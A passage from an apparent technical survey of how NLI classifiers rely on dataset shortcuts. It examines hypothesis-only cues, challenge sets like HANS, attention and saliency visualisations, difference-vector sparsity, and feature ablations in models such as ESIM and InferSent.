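p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In SNLI, the proportion of hypotheses labelled contradiction is 1.00 among those containing "Nobody", 0.88 for "sleeping" and 0.84 for "no". Most such words are rare, so a classifier needs many of them to reach 69% accuracy. However, the hypothesis-only model did no better than the majority baseline on four of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, including SICK, where people labelled existing sentence pairs.

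To see how much full classifiers depend on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, the rest. ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. However, fastText got every hard pair wrong by definition, so ESIM must often have used the premise to reach 71.3%. Some hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons, such as a disputed label.

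### What InferSent does with comparisons

Some shortcuts involve both texts, so hiding the premise cannot reveal them. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, looked for these in InferSent, whose head receives |u−v| and u∗v. They first measured how word overlap, negation and antonyms relate to the labels in SNLI. Contradictions make up a third of all pairs, but only 24.8% of the 10,000 pairs with the highest word overlap and 8.5% of the top 1,000. Among pairs that contain "no", "not" or "n't", 58.4% are contradictions and 20.0% are entailments. Among pairs whose hypothesis contains an antonym of a premise word, the figures are 61.2% and 18.0%.

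They then wrote comparison sentences for which these cues are useless. Every premise has the form "X is more Y than Z", as in "The woman is more cheerful than the man". There are 14,670 pairs of each type.

| Type | Entailed hypothesis | Contradictory hypothesis | InferSent | Averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | X is more Y than Z | Z is more Y than X | 50.37% | 50.0% |
| More/less | Z is less Y than X | X is less Y than Z | 50.35% | 30.24% |
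| Not | Z is not more Y than X | X is not more Y than Z | 45.24% | 48.98% |

The two hypotheses in each row contain the same words, so an encoder that averages word vectors gives them the same v, the same difference vector and the same product vector. A classifier using this encoder can therefore label at most half of the pairs correctly. In the first row, u also equals v, so the difference vector is zero for both entailment and contradiction. No classifier head can correct this, because averaging discards word order.

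InferSent's encoder reads words in order, but its errors follow the statistics of SNLI. It labelled nearly all the same-word pairs as entailments and nearly all the more/less pairs as contradictions, and it also preferred contradiction in the "not" row. Its 20-point lead over averaged vectors, a weak word-based model, in the more/less row is weak evidence that it used word order, because, as *Analyzing machine-learned representations* points out, a model can reach 50% on these pairs from the words alone.

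Dasgupta and colleagues then retrained InferSent from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparison pairs. The retrained model labelled over 99% of new comparison pairs correctly, and its SNLI accuracy stayed at about 85%. So the architecture, including its comparison features, can learn to classify these sentences correctly, but SNLI alone provided little training signal for doing so.

### Changing one word, or only the word order

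Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, isolated knowledge of word meanings. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in a premise from SNLI's training set, such as "saxophone" with "electric guitar". Every replacement also occurs in the training data. Because the premise and hypothesis share most of their words whatever the label, a classifier that treats word overlap as entailment will fail on the contradictions.

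ESIM's accuracy fell from 87.9% on SNLI to 65.6% on the new pairs. InferSent also scored 65.6%, according to *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018). These totals need care, because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions, and a classifier that always answered "contradiction" would get 87.4%. The breakdown is more informative. ESIM got 96.1% of colour pairs right, but only 21.0% of ordinal numbers and 3.3% of planets. Its accuracy depended on how many contradictions in the training data had the same two words in the same positions:

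| Contradictions with this word pair in training | ESIM accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

This resembles lexical memorisation, except that the classifier has learned pairs of words instead of single words. ESIM could therefore have a component that responds reliably when "red" is paired with "blue" without having one that responds to incompatible descriptions in general.

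In HANS, the test set from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but only some of the premises entail their hypotheses. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although a classifier that relies on word overlap would predict that it does. McCoy et al. suspected that classifiers would learn the rule that overlap means entailment from MultiNLI, because its training set has 2,158 examples that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a classifier could treat them as an exception and keep the rule.

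McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including ESIM and BERT. All four labelled nearly all the entailed HANS pairs correctly, but in most cases they got less than 10% of the non-entailed pairs right, where guessing would get half. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their accuracy was similar on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so word overlap probably did not cause their errors.

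HANS combines neutral and contradiction into one label, "non-entailment", so it cannot show whether a model detects contradiction. Training on examples like those in HANS raised the scores greatly, but sometimes introduced a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues included non-entailed passive sentences in the added data but no entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on the entailed passives.

### Swapping two words

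In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) took SNLI training pairs and swapped one word of the premise with one word of the hypothesis. For example, if the premise has "sunset" and the hypothesis has "sunrise", the new premise has "sunrise" and the new hypothesis has "sunset". The pair remains a contradiction because antonymy is symmetric. They tested ESIM, the Decomposable Attention model (which aligns words but ignores their order) and a simpler recurrent model.

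ESIM's accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 93.3%, but it could have achieved this by ignoring the exchange. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues therefore also made edits that often change the correct label. For the premise "An elderly woman sitting on a bench", they changed the hypothesis from "A young mother sits down" to "An aged mother sits down", which makes the correct label neutral. In one version of the test, ESIM's accuracy was 55.4% on pairs whose correct label had changed, and in 100 of its 131 errors it kept the label it had predicted before the edit.

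Some exchanged antonym pairs were "unseen", meaning that no training example had the two words in that order. On the 40 unseen pairs, accuracy was 60% for ESIM, 50% for the Decomposable Attention model and 40% for the recurrent model. The sample is small, but the contrast is large, since the Decomposable Attention model got 98% of the 580 seen pairs right. Accuracy showed no comparable drop on unseen pairs of a word and its hypernym, perhaps because the pretrained word vectors already contain information about hypernyms.

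The models may have learned which label usually goes with an ordered pair of words. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues calculated that this rule alone would score 89% on the exchanged antonyms. ESIM's signed difference might explain its own result, since exchanging the words roughly reverses the sign, and a network trained on one direction need not recognise the other. But the Decomposable Attention model has no such feature and did no better.

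### Swapping whole texts

Swapping the premise and hypothesis tests whether a classifier treats contradiction as symmetric. A contradiction should remain a contradiction after the swap. An entailment should usually become neutral, but paraphrases entail each other, so their label should stay the same. A neutral pair can become an entailment. For example, "I bought books" does not entail "I bought 5 books", but "I bought 5 books" entails "I bought books".

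A contradiction remains a contradiction when the premise and hypothesis are swapped only if the reader makes the same assumptions in both orders. Glockner and colleagues note that SNLI assumes the premise mentions the most prominent things in the scene. On a strict reading, the premise "The man is holding a saxophone" then contradicts the hypothesis "The man is holding a saxophone and a guitar", but swapping the two produces an entailment. Such pairs need a person to check their labels after the swap.

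In *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, Wang, Sun and Xing (2018) applied the test to SNLI. The table gives the percentage of pairs that received their original label before and after the swap. The 2017 bi-encoder is by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, and KIM is a version of ESIM that adds information about word relations from the dictionary database WordNet.

| Model | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
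|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 74.0 → 58.0 | 85.6 → 8.0 | 65.9 → 58.9 |
| InferSent | 85.9 → 68.2 | 88.0 → 8.7 | 79.5 → 71.2 |
| 2017 bi-encoder | 71.1 → 65.0 | 85.4 → 42.2 | 70.0 → 61.9 |
| ESIM | 86.1 → 70.1 | 88.4 → 32.4 | 80.1 → 72.0 |
| KIM | 84.5 → 79.6 | 89.5 → 9.5 | 78.1 → 67.5 |

The fall for entailment is desirable, but even the word-averaging model shows it, so it is weak evidence of understanding. The fall for contradiction, almost 18 points for InferSent, is more informative. InferSent's changed labels must come from the u and v blocks, because the swap leaves its comparison features unchanged. The v block may have learned cues such as "sleeping", which lose their effect when they move to the premise. Or the swapped pairs may be too unlike the training pairs, because captions and hypotheses differ in length and style.

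### Crossing contradiction with negation

To separate a relation from one particular shortcut, a test can include every combination of the two. Take two premises and two hypotheses about a shop:

| Pair | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Relation detector | Negation detector | Antonym detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop is open. | The shop is closed. | contradiction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
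| 2 | The shop is open. | The shop is not closed. | entailment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | The shop is shut. | The shop is closed. | entailment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The shop is shut. | The shop is not closed. | contradiction | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A label of 1 means "contradiction" and 0 means "no contradiction". A relation detector outputs 1 for pairs 1 and 4, while a negation detector outputs 1 for pairs 2 and 4. The negation detector gets half the pairs right, as does a detector that only detects that "open" and "closed" are antonyms. Each hypothesis occurs once with each label, so a hypothesis-only model also gets at most half right. Word overlap does not help, because the premise and hypothesis share as many words in pair 1 as in pair 3, and as many in pair 2 as in pair 4.

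Two numbers summarise how a contradiction score s behaves on the four pairs:

relation effect = (s₁ + s₄ − s₂ − s₃) / 2

negation effect = (s₂ + s₄ − s₁ − s₃) / 2

The relation detector has a relation effect of 1 and a negation effect of 0, and the negation detector has the reverse. A real classifier may have both effects. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0 would give a relation effect of 0.5 and a negation effect of 0.4. If the score is a sum of single-text scores, as with a linear head on [u; v], then s₁ + s₄ always equals s₂ + s₃, so the relation effect is zero.

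The same calculation works for a number inside the model, such as one entry of |u−v|. A large value for pairs 2 and 4 would suggest that the entry tracks negation, even if the entry is usually large for contradictions in SNLI. However, four pairs cannot rule out every shortcut. A rule that labels a pair a contradiction when it has either an antonym or a negation, but not both, would get all four right. A proper test would need many more words and sentence types, including contradictions that involve neither cue.

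### Shortcuts in newer data and models

Language models now write some NLI data, and this data also contains artifacts. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI but 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. Dataset builders can reduce such cues. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, guessing the label from word overlap gave an F1 of 57% before filtering and 40% on the final hard set.

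Older models still fail HANS after ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on non-entailed HANS pairs with high lexical overlap. Training that discounted automatically discovered shortcuts raised the score on those HANS pairs to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. Among newer models, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that the small Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS when prompted with a few examples, which is close to guessing. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI. Adding general natural-language guidance improved their HANS scores, mostly on non-entailed pairs. These results do not show how the strongest current models would do on HANS.

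Larger models have passed some of the old checks. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) replaced the premises of 279 mathematical pairs with an irrelevant true statement. Four newer models correctly labelled essentially all the resulting pairs neutral, whereas a model that relied on the hypothesis would have kept many of the original labels. The models did less well on symmetry, as about one in ten of the pairs they labelled contradictions got a different label when the premise and hypothesis were swapped.

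Negation remains difficult, but the typical error has changed. A classifier trained on SNLI may treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, whereas a language model may ignore it. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. In the crossed design, a classifier that made this error would behave like the antonym detector. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy also differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was expressed with a prefix or the word "not". Neither study used standard NLI tasks or examined difference and product vectors.

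### Can a model exploit a shortcut and still represent the relation?

A hypothesis-only baseline shows how well a classifier can label pairs without the premise, but a classifier that sees both texts may still use the premise. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger selected SNLI pairs that a model could label correctly from the hypothesis or from simple word patterns, then rewrote each premise so that the label changed. For a hypothesis about a girl riding her ox in a desert, they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

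RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, labelled about 73% of the 300 edited pairs correctly. It got 90% right when the label changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% when it changed from neutral to entailment. A word-based classifier given both texts got 16% of the edited pairs right. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that hypothesis-only baselines are a warning sign but do not prove that a model ignores the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, and found that full-input models may still rely on shortcuts in part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

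Even a model that relies on a shortcut may encode the information needed to do better. McCoy and colleagues think this is likely true of BERT. It scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, but it does well on tests of subject–verb agreement, so it probably distinguishes the two. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives direct evidence from image classifiers that relied on a misleading cue, which often still encoded the relevant feature well enough for a new last layer to use it. If the same holds for text-pair classifiers, contradiction could be decodable from a difference vector even when the head mostly uses negation words.

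*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that language models sometimes completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", but preferred "bird" less strongly than they did without the negation. Some part of the model had therefore detected the "cannot". Disabling certain attention components, which pass information between words, led the models to largely prefer the correct answer.

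## What do visualisations show?

Shortcut tests use only a classifier's answers. To find out what its components do, researchers have often plotted the network's internal values and looked for a pattern that matches the label. The table lists the main kinds of visualisation for text-pair classifiers, each with a result that would count against the claim that a component encodes a relation.

| Picture | What it plots | What would count against the claim |
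|---|---|---|
| Alignment heat map | How strongly each word of one text aligns with each word of the other | Pairs with different labels have the same map |
| Gate plot | How much of each word a recurrent network lets into its memory | The same words pass the gates when the relation is absent |
| Saliency map | How much a label's score responds to a tiny change in an input or internal value | Changing the salient words leaves the label as it was |
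| Size of the difference vector | The length of u−v for each pair, grouped by label | The labels overlap, or differ only because word overlap differs |
| Projection | One point per pair, with the difference vector reduced to two dimensions and the label shown by colour | The colours separate just as well with an untrained encoder |

Only plots of size and projections show the difference vector itself. The best-known pictures of NLI models are heat maps and gate plots.

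### The contradiction in ESIM's figure

Chen and colleagues expected ESIM's difference and product vectors to capture contradiction. They use a figure to explain one contradictory sentence pair. The figure compares ESIM with a variant that reads each sentence along its grammatical tree. Only the variant labelled the pair correctly.

Both models use LSTMs, recurrent networks with a memory. An LSTM's input gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each new input enters the memory. The figure plots the norm of this vector, a measure of its overall size, for each word or tree node, next to the alignment heat maps. In the tree variant, the norm is large at two hypothesis nodes that align with the same premise node. Chen and colleagues write that this helps the system decide on contradiction. In ESIM, the norms for "sitting" and "down" are small, and "sitting" aligns equally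 with "reading" and "standing".

This is a plausible explanation of one error, but the figure doesn't plot the difference or the product. Both vectors enter the second LSTM together with the original word vectors and their counterparts, so any of them could cause a large gate value.

The choice of pair also affects what a visualisation shows. On the 9,824 pairs in the SNLI test set, ESIM scored 88.0% and the tree variant 87.8%, and at least one of them was right on 91.7%. The tree variant alone was therefore right on about 360 pairs, and ESIM alone on about 380. A figure showing a pair that only ESIM got right might well have made the tree variant's alignments look unhelpful.

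### One premise with three hypotheses

A better comparison keeps the premise fixed and changes the label. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, did this with two versions of ESIM, which used vectors of 50 and 300 numbers. They paired the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses:

- "A kid is taking a nap in the garden" (contradiction)
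- "A kid is having fun in the garden with her family" (neutral)
- "A kid is having fun in the garden" (entailment)

The smaller model labelled all three pairs correctly, but its three alignment maps were fairly similar, so one cannot infer the label from the map. This is not evidence against the claim about difference vectors, because ESIM aligns the words before it computes their differences. "Playing" may need to align with "taking a nap" for the model to detect that the two conflict.

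Ghaeini and colleagues then plotted the saliency of each alignment score eᵢⱼ, defined as

|∂S(y) / ∂eᵢⱼ|

where S(y) is the score of the label that the model chose. These maps did differ. For the contradiction, the most salient alignments were "is playing" with "taking a nap" and the one involving "in the garden". For the neutral pair it was "kid" with "her family", and for the entailment "is having fun" with "kid is playing".

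They also compared the two models on the hypothesis "A man ordered a book". The larger model correctly predicted entailment for the premise "John ordered a book from amazon" and contradiction when "Mary" replaced "John". The smaller model predicted neutral both times. The two models' alignment maps looked alike, but the smaller model's saliency was concentrated on "ordered", while the larger model's was concentrated on the alignment of each name with "man".

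The gate plots covered both of ESIM's LSTMs, the one that encodes the texts and the one that processes the word-level comparisons. Ghaeini and colleagues again plotted saliency as well as size. For the neutral hypothesis, saliency was heavily concentrated on "with her family", the phrase that keeps the pair from being an entailment. For the contradiction, the first LSTM had high saliency at "taking" and "in", and the second mainly at "nap". This fits the idea that the comparison step narrows the model's focus to the conflict. However, the LSTMs that read from right to left sometimes peaked at other words.

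Saliency is still hard to connect to the difference vector. If wᵢⱼ is the alignment weight, a small change in eᵢⱼ changes the counterpart ãᵢ by

∂ãᵢ / ∂eᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ (bⱼ − ãᵢ)

The counterpart ãᵢ appears on its own, in the difference aᵢ−ãᵢ and in the product aᵢ∗ãᵢ. The saliency of eᵢⱼ adds up the effects of all three, and also includes the effect on the hypothesis word's counterpart. A map of these values therefore cannot show that the difference was responsible for the effect. Showing that would require plotting the derivative with respect to aᵢ−ãᵢ alone.

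The formula also shows how saliency can mislead about how much a word matters. In the earlier example with two hypothesis words, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the derivatives are (0.105, 0.105) and (−0.105, −0.105). Through this route the two words have equal saliency, although one has seven times the weight of the other. If the first weight rose to 0.999, both derivatives would shrink to about 0.001. A word can therefore be essential to the label and have almost no saliency because its alignment is already certain.

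Ghaeini and colleagues present selected examples but no statistics. Their evidence would be stronger if they had edited one word in each of several hundred pairs and counted how often the most salient alignment included the edited word.

### The attention debate and NLI

Alignment weights are a form of attention, the general name for weights that set how much each word contributes to an average. In 2019 researchers disagreed about whether such weights explain a model's output. Most of their experiments used models that classify single texts, such as film reviews, but some used the sentence pairs in SNLI.

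In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained a classifier that turns the hypothesis into one vector, uses it to weight the premise words, and computes the label from the weighted average. They reasoned that if attention explains the output, heavily weighted words should also matter by other measures. They used the gradient and "leave-one-out", which deletes a word and records how much the output changes. They compared the attention ranking with the ranking from each measure using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

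For contradictions in SNLI, the mean τ was 0.42 with gradients and 0.43 with leave-one-out, and the values for the other two labels were similar. The agreement was statistically significant for fewer than 60% of the contradictions. Replacing the recurrent encoder with a simple one that ignores context raised the mean τ with gradients to 0.59. Jain and Wallace suggest that the recurrent encoder lowers the agreement because its vector for "playing" may also contain information about every other word in the sentence.

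SNLI is a difficult case for this test. Its texts average only 14 words, so significance is hard to reach. It was also the only dataset where gradients did not agree with leave-one-out better than attention did. If those two measures disagree, a modest correlation between attention and either one is weak evidence against attention.

Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights, or searched for very different weights that gave nearly the same output. They often found such weights across their tasks, and concluded that the original weights could not be the explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected this second argument. They argued that a trained network computes its attention weights, so one cannot choose them freely, and that another possible explanation does not make the first one wrong. However,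 their experiments covered only single-text classification.

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tested attention on NLI. Shuffling the attention weights lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on film reviews and by 41.0 points, from 75.7%, on SNLI. They took this as evidence that attention is meaningful when the input is a pair of texts.

A simpler explanation is that shuffling the weights removes most of the information about the hypothesis. As Vashishth and colleagues describe the classifier, its final layers receive only the weighted average of the premise words, so the hypothesis can affect the label only through the weights. When they trained the model with equal weights from the start, it scored about 34%, close to guessing, as expected of a classifier that receives only the premise. The weights clearly carry information that the classifier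 needs, but this doesn't mean that the most heavily weighted words explain its predictions. The result also doesn't transfer to ESIM, where the hypothesis reaches the head by several routes.

*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compares attention with human judgement, using a version of SNLI in which annotators had highlighted the words that explain the label. On entailed pairs, a simple map of word similarity matched the highlights reasonably well, while the model's attention was only loosely related to them. Even a close match between attention and the highlights would have shown only that people find the attention map plausible, since the classifier could still rely on something else.

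### Which word pairs produce a bi-encoder's score?

A bi-encoder that compares whole sentences has no alignment weights to plot. Newer methods instead work backwards from its similarity score. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, start from an uninformative input made of padding and move towards the real text in small steps. At each step they measure how strongly each dimension of the sentence vector responds to each word. Averaging over the steps gives Uₖᵢ, the contribution of premise word i to dimension k of u, and likewise Vₖⱼ for the hypothesis. The dot product then splits into one number for each pair of words:

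u·v = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = Σₖ Uₖᵢ Vₖⱼ

The entries of the matrix A sum to the score, apart from a small error that shrinks with more steps. In one example, A links "not … good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other.

The same algebra could be applied to comparison features. Before the sum over k, the terms for one dimension add up to uₖvₖ, an entry of the product vector, so one could trace each entry back to pairs of words. The signed difference uₖ−vₖ contains only contributions from single words, which is the additivity problem again. The absolute difference does not split into word pairs either, because the model takes the absolute value after adding up the words' contributions. Möller and colleagues apply the method to similarity scores, not to a head that outputs NLI labels.

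Their results also show that a heat map with a few bright cells can mislead. In their best model, the top 5% of word pairs accounted for 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. To bring the standard deviation below 5%, they had to include at least 78% of the pairs. The contributions also depended on the layer. At one intermediate layer, 38% were negative, including those of the word "poorly", which reversed the meaning of a sentence. At the output layer, about 95% were positive, so the same conflict was no longer visible. Möller and colleagues say the method explains which pairs of features are relevant to a prediction, but not why.

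The exact version requires changing the model and training it further, which slightly reduced its agreement with human similarity ratings. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes an approximate version that works on unmodified models. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies it to encoders that compare images with text.

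A competing method, BiLRP, passes relevance back through the network layer by layer. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) tested it on a task with a known correct answer, in which the model had to match nouns and ignore other words. BiLRP's word pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, against 0.67 for comparing token vectors. Few visualisations in this field have passed such a test.

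But a method that succeeds on one task can still be unreliable in general. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) constructed two networks that compute the same function and differ only in the order in which they multiply three matrices. A method from the same family as BiLRP gave the two networks different attributions. Integrated gradients, on which Möller and colleagues build, gives such networks the same attributions, but those attributions correlated negatively with the effect of deleting words.

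One can check an attribution by changing the input. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) adds or removes parts of the input in order of their estimated importance and tracks the similarity score. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026), which attributes retrieval scores to individual tokens, acknowledges that attributions alone do not show that changing a token would change what the system retrieves. Opitz and colleagues recommend treating each method as one piece of evidence. They note that several independent studies suggest that similarity models give too little weight to negation, which would lead the models to score many contradictory sentences as similar.

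### The size and sparsity of the difference vector

The simplest plot of the difference vector shows its length for each label. If u and v have length 1, this adds nothing to cosine similarity, because

‖u−v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

A long difference vector may mean that two texts contradict each other or are unrelated. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how the difference is spread over the dimensions.

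Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseCL*, measured this. They reasoned that if each dimension stood for one clear aspect of meaning, two contradictory passages would differ greatly in a few dimensions and hardly at all in the rest, so their difference vector would be sparse. For a difference vector x with d dimensions, they used the Hoyer measure,

sparsity = (√d − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary length. It is 0 if all entries are equally large and 1 if only one is non-zero. The two-dimensional difference (0.1, 0.9) scores about 0.75.

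Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write paraphrases and contradictions of passages from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. They then compared a standard sentence encoder with a version they had trained to make the differences between contradictory passages sparse.

| Median sparsity | Random pairs | Paraphrases | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 0.212 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| After training for sparsity | 0.212 | 0.281 | 0.632 |

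In the standard encoder, sparsity did not distinguish contradictions from paraphrases or even from random pairs. The differences between its 768-dimensional vectors scored about 0.21, as would random noise drawn independently from a normal distribution in each dimension.

This is perhaps unsurprising for a model that compares texts by cosine similarity. Rotating all its vectors would leave every cosine and distance unchanged, but could turn a difference of (0, 1) into (0.71, 0.71), reducing its sparsity from 1 to 0. Cosine similarity therefore does not favour encodings that reserve a dimension for one aspect of meaning. InferSent and Sentence-BERT were trained with |u−v|, which does depend on the choice of dimensions, so their difference vectors could behave differently.

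After the special training, the contradictions stood out. Adding sparsity to cosine similarity also improved retrieval of contradictory passages on this data, from 0.595 to 0.967 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. In a separate test on debate arguments, Xu and colleagues increased the number of paraphrases of the query in the collection from one to three. The score of a cosine model trained for the task fell from 0.471 to 0.228, while the score with sparsity added stayed at about 0.62.

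So training can make a difference vector reflect contradiction, at least for this data. A shortcut may still explain part of the result. The training penalised sparse differences between a passage and the contradictions of other passages, so the encoder could not succeed just by marking every contradiction. But it could check whether the two passages share a topic and whether one of them looks false. One of the contradictions describes ice hockey as a non-contact sport played on grass, which is recognisable as false without the original. A useful control would compare this passage with a paraphrase of itself. Both are false but they agree, so their difference should not be sparse.

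### How a projection can mislead

A projection plots the difference vectors of a few thousand pairs in two dimensions, with each point coloured by its label. A separate cluster of contradictions does not establish that the vector encodes contradiction, although it looks like more direct evidence.

However, training on the labels tends to produce such clusters whatever the classifier has learned. A shortcut word like "sleeping" is enough to shift many contradictions in the same direction, and the plot then looks much the same as if the encoder had compared the texts.

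Contradiction is symmetric, which allows a simple test of the signed difference, u−v. Swapping the texts reverses its sign, so a cluster of contradictions on one side of the origin moves to the other side, although the relation has not changed. The cluster's position must therefore partly reflect which text was the premise, for example because captions are longer than hypotheses.

The projection method adds its own distortions. t-SNE, a popular choice, computes how likely each point is to have each other point as its neighbour, then looks for a flat arrangement that reproduces these probabilities. It adjusts the scale around each point so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. As a result, tight and loose clusters can appear similar in size, and the gap between two clusters is a poor measure of their real distance. With some settings, even random data form clumps.

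Principal component analysis, the other common method, is linear and keeps the two directions in which the points vary most. These directions may reflect topic or sentence length, so the labels could look mixed even though another direction separates them perfectly. A plot without clusters is therefore not good evidence that the relation is missing.

### Checks, and a number in place of the picture

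A statistic computed from the full vectors avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional plot. For example, one can find each difference vector's nearest neighbour and count how often the two have the same label. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is about 33%. In SNLI, one should ignore neighbours with the same premise, because they share u and usually have different labels.

This number should be compared with several baselines. Shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the number shows how much agreement arises by chance. Retraining the classifier on shuffled labels is a stricter test. If the training pairs still form clean clusters, the clusters come from memorisation, and only pairs the classifier has not seen are informative.

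An encoder with random weights is another baseline. It has learned nothing about NLI, but its vectors still depend on the words, so any agreement above chance comes from properties like length, vocabulary and word overlap.

The remaining checks concern the choice of test pairs. One check holds out vocabulary, for instance by removing all training pairs that contrast "red" with "blue" and then testing on that contrast. Another compares contradictions only with entailments that have the same proportion of shared words. The four pairs about the shop balance negation and antonyms as well as word overlap.

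Suppose agreement is 60% for the trained encoder on ordinary test pairs, 45% for an untrained one, and 36% for the trained encoder once word overlap is matched. Most of the separation would then be due to word overlap, even if the projection of the ordinary pairs showed three clear clusters. If agreement instead stayed near 60% on the matched pairs and on the held-out contrasts, that would be good evidence that the relation can be decoded from the difference vector, but it would not show whether the classifier's head relies on it.

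## What does removing a component show?

An ablation can test whether the classifier needs a component, which a plot does not show. Researchers can either train a new classifier without the component or overwrite the component's values in a trained classifier while it runs. The best-known ablations of difference and product vectors all use the first method.

### Accuracy with and without the features

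Mou and colleagues trained their tree-based model on SNLI with six combinations of features. Their difference is signed.

| Features | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| product | 73.8% | 72.5% |
| difference | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| u and v | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| u, v and product | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| u, v and difference | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| u, v, difference and product | 82.4% | 82.1% |

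The product did worst alone, but it helped when added to u and v. The difference looks more useful than the product on the test set and about equally useful on the validation set. Each set has about 10,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Mou and colleagues give only one result per combination, so we can't tell how much the accuracies would change if they trained the same model again.

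Since a linear layer can already compute u−v from u and v, Mou and colleagues attribute the gain from adding it to easier training. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one unit of the first layer has weights p for u, q for v and r for u−v. Its output depends only on the totals, p+r for u and q−r for v. For a given pair, a step of gradient descent changes p in proportion to u, q in proportion to v, and r in proportion to u−v. Let s = u+v and d = u−v. The totals then change in proportion to

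without the difference block: (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2

with the difference block: (s + 3d)/2 and (s − 3d)/2

The extra u−v block triples the part of each training step that depends on how the texts differ and leaves the rest unchanged. Mou and colleagues also penalised squared weights, and with the extra block, the smallest possible penalty for a given weighting of u−v is a third of what it would otherwise be. So a feature can raise accuracy by making comparison easier to learn, without adding any information about the relation.

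When Chen and colleagues removed both the difference and the product from ESIM, test accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.0% to 87.0%. They never removed just one of the two. Several other changes lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Accuracy was 87.1% when they replaced average and maximum pooling with a sum, 87.3% when they replaced the second recurrent network with a simple feedforward network, and 86.5% when they stopped matching hypothesis words to counterparts in the premise. By this measure, the two comparison features together matter about as much as the pooling method, which the paper does not describe as capturing contradiction.

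Removing the features also halved the input to the next layer, leaving it with fewer weights. Training accuracy fell too, from 92.6% to 91.5%, so the smaller layer may explain some of the drop in test accuracy. That drop was significant in a paired t-test, which probably compared the two models' answers pair by pair. If so, chance in the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain the drop, but the test doesn't account for random variation between training runs.

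### What the features do to the encoder

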